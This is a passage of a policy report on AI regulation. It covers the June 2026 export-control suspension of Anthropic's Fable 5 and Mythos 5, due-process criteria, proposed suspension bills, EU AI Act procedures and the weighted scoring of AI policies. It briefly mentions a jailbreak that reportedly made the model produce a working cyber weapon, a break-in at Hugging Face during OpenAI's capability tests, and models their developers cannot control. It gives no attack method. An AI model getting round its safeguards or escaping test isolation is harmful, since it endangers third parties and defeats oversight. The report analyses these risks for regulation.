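State rules also affect people in other states through contracts and products. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three similar state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models nationwide. People in the other 47 states may share the protection and the costs without having elected any of the legislators who passed the laws.

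### Who bears the harm when there is no rule

Leaving AI unregulated also has winners and losers. In the earlier example of three precautions, isolating risky tests cost a developer $10 million a year and prevented $100 million in expected harm. If no law requires the isolation and the developer skips it, the developer saves $10 million while other people bear the $100 million in expected harm. That outcome fails even the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the developer's savings are too small to compensate those people.

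In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI ran the tests to learn what its models could do, but Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI isolated the models, suffered the attack. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of that harm, but liability works least well for catastrophes.

A loss caused by AI can also hurt poor people more than its dollar amount suggests. A family without savings may lose its home after a fraud that a richer family could absorb. With a power of 1.4, a $1,000 loss to someone on half the reference income counts as about $2,640. Anyone who uses weights to criticize the cost of a rule should also apply them to the losses people would suffer without it. But there is very little evidence on the incomes of people harmed by AI, so any weighted estimate would rest mostly on assumptions.

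The government can restrict AI companies and their customers even without a safety law. In June 2026, when Congress had passed no frontier safety law, the Commerce Department cited national security and imposed export controls that made Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. According to CSIS, the export order barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so the burden fell on foreign customers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

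Ramzanali and Lenhart also warn that rules for a few frontier companies won't fix older problems, such as concentrated markets and corporate surveillance. Someone whose main complaint is that a data broker sells her location gains little from a rule on biological weapons. This counts against the rule only if passing it uses up time or political support that a privacy law needed, but the rule's supporters shouldn't list her among the people it protects.

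People in other countries and future generations have the least influence over the choice. A virus or a cyberattack can cross borders, yet CSIS found that people from the world's poorer countries were conspicuously absent from the process that shaped these rules. Future people can't take part at all. If a bad rule slowed medicine and science, they would inherit less wealth and knowledge, but they could make up some of that loss later. Because they could not recover from a catastrophe that permanently damaged civilization, irreversible harm to them should have its own line in the table, even when nobody can put a number on it.

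## Whether affected parties can contest decisions

Foreign and American customers lost access to Anthropic's newest models at the same time in June 2026, and neither group had a chance to argue that it was harmless. An official can apply a rule to the wrong model because of a mistaken report, even if the rule rests on good evidence, reduces a risk with little burden and shares that burden fairly. Letting affected parties contest decisions is the main protection against that kind of mistake.

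### The parts of contestability

A right to contest a decision has seven parts:

1. **Notice:** the agency tells the affected party what it intends to do, early enough for a reply.
2. **Reasons:** it explains the facts and the legal power behind the decision.
3. **Access to the evidence:** the party can see the test results or reports, or at least a summary if the details are secret.
4. **A hearing:** the party can respond, in writing or in person, to someone who can change the outcome.
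5. **An independent reviewer:** someone other than the original decision-maker, usually a judge, examines the decision.
6. **A deadline:** the review finishes while the answer still matters.
7. **A remedy:** the reviewer can cancel or narrow the decision, or order compensation.

If a process for contesting decisions lacks one part, the other parts can be useless. A developer can't rebut a decision at a hearing if it has been told only that its model is "unsafe". If a court takes two years to rule in a startup's favor, the startup may already have gone bankrupt.

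Having a say in a rule is different from being able to challenge a decision under it. Two tax cases from Denver show how US law separates them. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged particular landowners for paving a street, and the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%. The Court held that nobody had a right to an individual hearing, because the people affected could take their complaints to the politicians they elected.

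A developer can submit comments when an agency sets a compute threshold, but it should get its own hearing when the agency decides that one of the developer's models is too dangerous to sell. Comments on the threshold can't replace that hearing, because a developer commenting in 2026 couldn't respond to a test result from 2028. The distinction between a general rule and a decision about one company is less clear when a rule covers only five companies, because a small change of wording may single one of them out.

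### How much procedure a decision needs

Going through every step before every decision would be slow and expensive. US courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials concluded, after an exchange of letters, that he was no longer disabled, and stopped the payments. He could have a hearing afterward, but he argued that it should come first. The Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

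1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of more procedure.

Courts don't put numbers on these factors, but invented ones make the logic clearer. Suppose a mistaken suspension would cost a developer $100 million, and a hearing beforehand would cut the chance of a mistake from 20% to 5%. The hearing would then save the developer an expected $15 million. If the hearing costs officials $200,000 and the delay exposes the public to $1 million in expected harm, officials should hold the hearing first. If the delay exposes the public to $50 million in expected harm, they should suspend the model and hold the hearing afterward.

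Eldridge's case also shows how much the result depends on the inputs. The two sides' estimates of the share of decisions that officials later reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court thought letters were usually accurate enough, because disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' reports, and noted that anyone who won later would get back pay. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that the Eldridges had already lost their home to foreclosure. A small company that suddenly loses the model its product runs on could be in a similar position.

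### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic's Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June 2026, the company publicly released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

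*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble before the order. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary about it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

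Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs an export license. It has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis, but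 finds no precedent for using this power to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, but the essay expresses doubt that this possibility is enough. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because export law covers information needed to use controlled items and some of a model's answers might qualify.

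In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications but don't have to approve "is informed" letters (S&P Global, 2026). The order did badly on nearly all seven parts.

| Part | What Anthropic got |
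|---|---|
| Notice | 90 minutes to comply, after informal requests, according to officials |
| Reasons | Two legal citations but no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. The government didn't publish the letter, though Bloomberg did four days later. |
| Access to the evidence | A verbal account. Anthropic had to work out which report was probably behind the order. |
| Hearing | None beforehand, and private negotiations afterward |
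| Independent reviewer | None |
| Deadline | None for the government to justify the order or end it |
| Remedy | An exemption for some trusted users of Mythos 5 after 14 days, and the end of the order after 18 |

Anthropic would have had a hard time in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets judges strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary or badly reasoned. A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but can't win just by showing that officials misjudged the evidence. Commerce's regulations generally offer an appeal to the under secretary in charge of export controls. That was Kessler, whose boss, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter.

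The first plaintiff was a customer, Legion LegalTech, a startup that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It argued on June 23 that the order went beyond every law that might authorize it. The government lifted the order on June 30, before any ruling, and Legion had dropped its claims by July 7 (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the legal questions are still open.

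Courts can sometimes review decisions that the government defends on national security grounds, as they did in another dispute between Anthropic and the government. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, a court issued a preliminary injunction that kept the sanctions from taking effect. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a September briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reported that a court had struck down the blacklisting.

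### Applying the three factors to the order

A court might not have applied the *Mathews* test to the June order. The test covers only losses of liberty or property, and the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Its three factors are still a good guide to what procedures the government should have offered.

The private interest was large. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and Legion said losing the model threatened its own survival. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, and that the ban covered cyber defenders in allied countries. Nobody announced any compensation when the order ended.

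Rozenshtein sets out two conflicting accounts, and the risk of a mistake depends on which is right. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that it revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

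Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, and testers could have settled that part quickly by giving both models the same code. Rasser notes that CAISI, the government's model-testing center, had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements to test both companies' models before release. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, so officials already knew something about the model. Kessler told the committee that the government had made its own assessment, but without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether it included this comparison.

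The government's interest was serious. If officials believed that a jailbreak had put a powerful hacking tool in the hands of foreign intelligence services, a long hearing would have been reckless. A week's public notice would have given those services more time to use the tool, and publishing the details would have taught others the method. Informal requests may have already failed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic had also acknowledged that someone would probably one day find a jailbreak that defeated its safeguards across the board.

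This urgency could justify suspending access before a full hearing. It doesn't explain why Anthropic got no written evidence about its own model, or why no independent party examined the order over the next 18 days. Providing that evidence and examining the order would not have required telling the public how the jailbreak worked.

A reviewer could also have narrowed the order. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. On June 26 Commerce exempted the company's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, so a narrower order was evidently workable.

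The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that officials should also treat like cases alike, which the three factors leave out. If other models were equally dangerous, their developers should have received letters too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which added to suspicions of retaliation. Published reasons would have helped outsiders judge whether the order was based on security or politics.

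Even the way the order ended leaves the facts uncertain. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity, while Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Those promises may have reduced a real danger or given the government a way to retreat.

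### Going to a judge first

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill under which the government would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Anthropic had just been the target of an order with no judge involved, so its interest in this design is obvious. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the procedure:

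1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically examines the developer and its models. The developer can pay the evaluator if the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk, it tells Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. Commerce can ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.
4. The judge can suspend it if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only three kinds of danger count: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that their developers can no longer control.

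This would provide the independent reviewer that Anthropic lacked in June. It would also make Commerce present its evidence to someone who could reject it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that the government should instead take the model down first and defend the decision in court soon afterward, because some AI disasters would be permanent. He also objects that the developer would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He thinks the damage thresholds are too high, since an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would not meet them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt a deployment.

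Going to court first doesn't have to delay action against a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compares the proposal to existing law on urgent workplace dangers, which lets the Labor Department ask a judge for a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The order can last up to five days.

The standard of proof is a bigger obstacle. Suppose Commerce can show a 5% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people this month. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the bill's threshold, but a judge might still refuse to call an attack imminent when it probably won't happen. A better bill would require the judge to consider the probability and size of the harm together, and would require less proof for a three-day suspension than for a three-month one.

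The bill also may not prevent another order like the one in June. According to CNA, it would bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model. But Commerce sent the June letter, and Cimino says the bill would not replace export controls. If Commerce could still send a private letter, it would have little reason to go to court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the text an early, private draft, so there is still time to close this gap.

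### Disputing a classification in Europe

The EU's AI Act lets a developer dispute whether the strictest duties for general-purpose models should apply to it. Under Article 52, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument if the developer doesn't support it well enough. When the Commission classifies a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask it to reconsider, but only after six months and with new, detailed reasons.

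Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is closer to what happened in June, and developers get stronger protection against it. Article 94 gives them the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In an urgent case they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

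A developer usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. If the Commission has imposed a fine, the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

These rules provide most of the seven parts, but a final judgment can easily take more than a year. That delay is tolerable in a dispute over classification, because the company can keep selling its model while it complies and disputes the classification. In a recall, the court's power to suspend the decision would matter far more than its final judgment. The Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how the procedure works in a crisis.

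### Customers, rivals and people at risk

Customers, as well as developers, can have reason to object to a decision. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and, as Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, complained that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. Customers also know things the developer may not, such as how long a hospital would need to switch to another system. A law should let them submit that evidence during the review, even if only the developer gets a full hearing.

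Short orders are especially hard for customers to contest. An 18-day suspension will usually end before a court can rule, as Legion's case showed, and the government can then impose another. US courts sometimes decide a case after an order has ended if the same dispute is likely to come up again, but a ruling within days would be much more useful to a business that has lost its main tool.

A rival may know about a real danger and also profit from a suspension. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, but Rasser also describes Amazon as a competitor. Regulators should accept reports from rivals, test them independently and show them to the accused company. Competitors also need a way to object to leniency, for example if an agency exempts one developer from tests that the others must pass. Article 89 of the AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain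 about its developer.

People exposed to a risk that a regulator ignores find it hardest to contest its decisions. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. But in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, because the Clean Air Act limited the reasons the agency could give for refusing.

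The wording of an AI law could affect whether the public can enforce it. If the law says an agency "may" investigate a dangerous model, the public has almost nothing to enforce. But if the agency must answer a well-supported petition within 60 days and publish its reasons, a court can at least make it answer. The law could let many people submit petitions but fewer people sue, so that rivals can't use lawsuits to hold up every release.

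The other routes are partial substitutes:

- **Complaints:** Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone report a suspected violation to a national authority. The authority has to take the complaint into account but doesn't have to act on it.
- **State attorneys general:** Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, so a resident who thinks a developer has ignored its safety plan has to persuade that office. States can also act when Washington doesn't. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. A federal law that overrides state rules could weaken this check.
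- **Whistleblowers:** Outsiders can't object to a danger they don't know about. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have less protection.
- **Private suits:** The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill described in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), would let people sue developers for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Such suits give injured people a judge who doesn't depend on the regulator, but usually only after the harm.

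### Delay against error

When someone reports an imminent danger, officials can suspend a harmless model or leave a dangerous one available while they investigate. Suppose a mistaken suspension costs $50 million a day. If the report is true, leaving the model available causes $200 million a day in expected harm, which is what a daily chance of one in 5,000 of a $1 trillion disaster comes to. Suspending first is the better choice if:

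chance the report is true × $200 million > chance it is false × $50 million

Officials should suspend the model whenever the report has more than a 20% chance of being true. The length of the review doesn't change that threshold, because the losses from suspending wrongly and from wrongly leaving the model running both grow by the day, but a longer review makes a mistake much more expensive. If the chance is 30%, officials should suspend even though they will be wrong seven times out of ten. The expected cost of a mistaken suspension is then $105 million if the review takes three days and $630 million if it takes 18.

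The usual compromise is a provisional order followed by a prompt review. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy food they believed was rotten without first holding a hearing, since the owner could sue for damages if the inspectors were wrong. Suspending a model is easier to reverse than destroying food, but a customer that goes out of business before the review needs a similar right to damages.

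Rasser, who works at a US think tank on technology and security, proposes a version for AI. An agency would have 72 hours to check a report of an acute threat before issuing a temporary order. It would then need independent validation and a written finding within 30 days, and courts could review the result. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Its response would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might call for a software fix and closer monitoring, while only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

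Three days may be too long for the worst cases. With the figures above and a 30% chance that the report is true, leaving the model available for 72 hours costs an expected $180 million, compared with $105 million for suspending it. A law could allow a suspension during those 72 hours if a senior official signs and gives the developer a written statement of the reasons.

The timetable also depends on having enough qualified staff. Rasser says that CAISI can't do this job today with roughly 30 people, and he wants Congress to build a better-funded agency around it. He argues that the new agency could meet the 72-hour deadline because it would check one specific claim against results from its pre-release tests of the model. That is plausible for a jailbreak in a familiar model, but less so for a danger nobody has tested before. If the agency can't finish in time, automatic expiry could put a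 dangerous model back on the market, so a judge should be able to grant a short extension.

A series of extensions can turn a temporary order into a permanent ban without anyone proving that a ban is justified, so the government should need stronger evidence for each extension. Reasonable grounds might be enough for the first three days, but after a month the government should have to show that the danger is more likely real than not, or that the possible harm is so large that a smaller chance justifies the suspension. If the evidence is secret, the judge can examine it in private with the developer's security-cleared lawyers.

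## Combining the criteria into one judgment

Few rules do equally well on every criterion. An emergency power to suspend AI models might rest on good evidence and prevent a lot of harm but give developers no way to appeal. A reporting law might be fair and easy to challenge but prevent much less harm. To choose between them, an analyst has to decide how far a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another.

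### Weighted scores and minimum requirements

The usual method is a weighted score. The analyst scores each rule on each criterion, for example from 0 to 10, multiplies each score by a weight for the criterion's importance, and adds the results. If the weights add up to 1, the total stays on the same scale. *A totally non-compensatory multi-criteria method for evaluating and improving level of satisfaction* (2025), a paper on rating airport terminals, calls such methods compensatory because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.

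A minimum requirement on a criterion prevents high scores elsewhere from compensating for a low score on that criterion. Any rule that scores below the minimum fails.

The two methods can give opposite answers. In this invented example, "net benefit" combines a rule's effect on the risk with its total costs:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 8 | 5 |
| Net benefit | 7 | 5 |
| Distribution | 4 | 7 |
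| Contestability | 2 | 7 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **5.25** | **6.0** |
| **Total with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1** | **6.3** | **5.6** |
| **Minimum of 3 on every criterion** | **Fails** | **Passes** |

The same facts about the two rules can lead to different judgments. Rule B wins with equal weights, and rule A wins when evidence and net benefit count for more. If a rule must score at least 3 on every criterion, A fails whatever the weights are.

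It helps to calculate the weights at which the ranking changes. Suppose evidence and net benefit have the same weight as each other, and so do distribution and contestability. Rule A then ranks above Rule B when evidence and net benefit together have more than about 62% of the total weight. Two people who set that share at 60% and 65% almost agree about what matters, but they would choose different rules.

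A useless rule can also get a good weighted score. A rule that scores 1 on evidence, 1 on net benefit, and 10 on both distribution and contestability gets 5.5 with equal weights, which beats rule A. But an excellent appeals process adds very little if the rule prevents almost no harm. Evidence and net benefit therefore need their own minimum scores.

Minimums have the opposite weakness. A rule that scores 3 on everything would pass while A fails, though A is better on three of the four criteria. Minimums also don't rank the rules that pass. A sensible procedure is to screen the rules with minimums, then use weights to rank those that remain.

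Before rejecting a rule that falls short, the analyst should check whether an amendment would fix it. If a right to prompt independent review raised A's contestability score from 2 to 6, A's total with equal weights would be 6.25. The amended rule would then pass the minimum and score higher than B.

### Where value judgments enter

Every step of this method involves a value judgment, including choosing the criteria and deciding what counts as an 8. Weights are the most obvious example. If evidence has a weight of 0.4 and contestability has a weight of 0.1, one extra point on evidence is worth four points on contestability. Stating weights as trade-offs like this makes them easier to argue about. When Carvão and colleagues showed experts the percentage weights in their scoring tool, the experts found them too abstract to criticize.

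A criterion's weight should also depend on how much the options differ on it. The British government's guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends "swing weighting," which bases each weight on how much the gap between the best and worst options matters. Suppose one rule costs $500 million a year and another costs $510 million. If the analyst gives the cheaper rule 10 for cost and the other 0, a large weight on cost would let a $10 million difference dominate the result. The weight should reflect how much that $10 million matters, even if cost is very important in general.

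Averaging the scores can penalize a rule twice for the same weakness. Weak evidence can lower both the rule's evidence score and the estimate of prevented harm used to calculate its net benefit. An average also treats the step from 1 to 2 as worth as much as the step from 7 to 8, but for contestability, moving from no appeal to a basic one may be worth far more than improving a good appeals process.

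Readers can check these judgments if the analyst publishes:

- the reasons and sources for each score, with a range where the evidence is uncertain
- the weights and minimums, who chose them, and whether they did so before seeing the ranking
- the ranking under weights that a reasonable opponent would choose
- the point at which the preferred rule changes

The British guide *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* has analysts check the scores with stakeholders, then assign weights, then test the ranking. This order makes it harder to adjust a score so that a favored option wins.

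Publishing the weights leaves open who should choose them. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that AI regulation is too complex and contested for a purely technical approach, and that policymakers should deliberate with others about what AI systems do to society. He also criticizes the EU's AI Act for having no mechanism to assess the benefits of AI systems alongside their risks. Both points apply to scoring. Safety specialists choosing the criteria alone may leave out the medical advances a rule would delay, while developers doing so may leave out people exposed to accidents. Deliberation may not produce agreement, but participants can use the weights to see whether they disagree about facts or about priorities.

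### Scoring what a policy emphasizes

Carvão and colleagues scored how strongly a text emphasizes each of their five policy goals by dividing the goals into 31 weighted items. The safety and security goal has seven items, including testing (25% of the weight) and whistleblower protection (10%). The team based the weights on patterns in existing policies, interviews with 24 experts and its own judgment.

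For its main dataset, the team chose 91 policies as good examples of the five goals and split them into 1,854 overlapping passages of about 200 words. An embedding model then compared each passage with each item's definition by turning both into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. For each item, the software kept only the policy's best-matching passage. The policy's score for each goal is the weighted average of these matches.

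For California's SB 53, this gives a safety score of 55.3. Weighting all seven safety items equally would lower it only slightly, to 55.0, because the law's scores on them are fairly close. Weights matter much more when scores are far apart, as they are for rules A and B.

The method detects topics, but the team warns that it can't tell whether a clause promotes something, restricts it or creates an exemption from it. A clause that freed developers from audits could therefore score as well on audits as one that required them. Several of the experts also warned that a policy's effect depends on funding and enforcement as well as its wording.

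The team's main finding is that most policies address several goals at once. The 20 texts chosen to exemplify safety policy averaged about 55 on national security and 53 on safety, and only nine scored highest on safety. Some of that overlap is real, since protecting AI systems from hackers serves both goals. But the team acknowledges that embedding models tend to squeeze scores into a narrow range, and some results are hard to believe. SB 53 scores 48 on antitrust, while the Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of US antitrust law, scores 41. This may be because the antitrust items describe competition in modern AI markets.

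The team also gave its 31 items to six commercial language models and asked them to score one policy for each goal. For safety, it used SB 53:

| Scored by | Safety and security | National security | Civil and human rights | Industrial policy | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own model | 55 | 51 | 52 | 49 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 8 | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
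| Gemini 3 Pro | 79 | 11 | 13 | 23 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 68 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 50 | 0 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58 | 4 | 21 | 24 | 16 |

Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models concentrate on a policy's main theme and neglect its secondary goals, though they don't claim their own model is better overall. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the scales differ. The team told the commercial models to give 0 to a topic the text didn't address and 100 to one that was central and enforceable, but its own model measures similarity of meaning. On the commercial models' scale, an antitrust score of 0 seems reasonable for a law about catastrophic risk.

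The disagreement among the commercial models is more informative because they all had the same instructions. Their safety scores for one law range from 50 to 79, so a legislator shouldn't rely on a single chatbot's score. The same caution applies to the team's public website, whose prototype uses commercial models for scoring.

As a further check, the team applied its method to 883 US policy documents from the AGORA database. Its model, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 assigned broadly similar numbers of documents to antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, and differed mainly over whether documents belonged under safety or national security. The tool therefore seems reasonable for sorting many bills by subject, but a difference of a few points between two bills means little.

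### Scoring a country's policies

A single law can look weak because another law or agency does part of the work. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, therefore propose scoring a country's whole collection of AI policies as it stood on a fixed date. They designed the framework around China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union. It has 25 criteria in five categories:

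- **AI risk governance and safety:** 5 criteria, including audits and human oversight
- **Effectiveness and feasibility:** 6 criteria, including enforceability and the resources a policy needs
- **Comprehensiveness and scope:** 5 criteria, including the range of risks that policies cover
- **User rights, protection and agency:** 4 criteria, including privacy and accountability
- **Socioeconomic impact and innovation:** 5 criteria, including economic growth and public trust

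Each criterion has several parts, which evaluators score from 1 to 5. A 1 means a proper search found no relevant provision, a 3 means the provision is concrete but incomplete, and a 5 means it is detailed and states who must do what. Evaluators must cite the text behind every score. They first score independently, then record how closely they agreed before discussing their differences.

The framework distinguishes missing policies from missing information. If evaluators can't tell whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. Suppose a criterion has three parts, and a country scores 4 on two of them but has published nothing clear about the third. Its average is 4.0, whereas scoring the third part as 1 would lower it to 3.0. Leaving out the unknown part avoids penalizing a country because its documents are hard to find or translate, but it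 could reward secrecy. Evaluators must therefore report what share of the items they could score.

By default, each category gets 20% of the weight. Prabhakar and colleagues present this as a transparent starting point, and they let researchers use other weights if they declare and justify them before scoring and also report the default result. But even equal weights involve a value judgment. The rights category has four criteria and the effectiveness category has six, so privacy gets 5% of the total weight and enforceability about 3.3%. Moving a criterion from one category to another would change its importance without anyone openly deciding to change it.

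In the overall score, high scores in some categories can offset a low score in another. A country that scores 5 in four categories and 1 on rights gets 4.2, while a country that scores 4 in every category gets 4.0. Prabhakar and colleagues want evaluators to report category results so that readers can see the weakness, but they don't set a minimum score. An analyst who thinks basic rights are essential would have to add one.

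Their main worked example concerns legal force, only one part of enforceability. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5 because they are binding legislation, while Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework would score 2. The full scoring of countries is left to later work, so nobody knows yet how often independent evaluators would agree.

Neither this framework nor Carvão and colleagues' tool measures whether a rule works. A government could get a high score for a carefully drafted law that it never enforces. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) comes closer by comparing policy options on simulated reductions in harm, public opinion and experts' estimates of cost. But a simulated reduction is a forecast, which needs checking against what happens once a policy is in force.

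### A test of impartiality

Someone can follow all these steps and still favor the side they started on. One way to detect this is to apply the same standards to the rule, its alternatives and having no rule. A critic who demands controlled trials before supporting mandatory audits should ask for equally strong evidence that insurers or lawsuits would prevent the same accidents. A supporter who counts every accident that might happen without the rule should also count the useful products the rule would delay.

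Minimums should also apply to every option, including having no rule. Rule A fails because it gives developers too little chance to contest decisions. But without a rule, the people exposed to a dangerous test may also have no say in it, as Hugging Face had none in July 2026. If every option falls below the minimum, the analyst has to improve one of them or relax the minimum for all of them.

The other half of the test is to ask whether the verdict would be the same if different people had proposed the rule. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an experiment to test whether people prefer AI rules developed by governments to rules developed by private firms. It predicts that they will, and that the preference will be stronger among left-leaning people. An analyst can run a smaller version by asking several colleagues to score a proposal with the names of its sponsors and supporters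 removed, and others to score the original. Well-known bills are hard to disguise, so this works best early in a debate.

Suppose colleagues who know that OpenAI backs a rule score it two points lower on evidence than colleagues who read a version without names. The first group should be able to name a claim that depends on OpenAI's word, such as an unpublished test result. If they can't, they should use the second group's score.

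If a rule gives officials broad discretion, the analyst should also consider how different officials would use it. Someone who supports letting the Commerce Department suspend dangerous models should consider how an administration they distrust would use that power. If this changes their mind, the text probably depends too much on the good judgment of whoever holds office, and it needs a narrower definition of danger or a stronger right of review. An opponent should imagine officials they trust holding the same power. If they would then support the rule, they should propose limits that would make it acceptable under any administration.

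## The criteria applied to the FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, combines most of the main kinds of AI safety rule, so every criterion can be applied to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

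### What the bill would do

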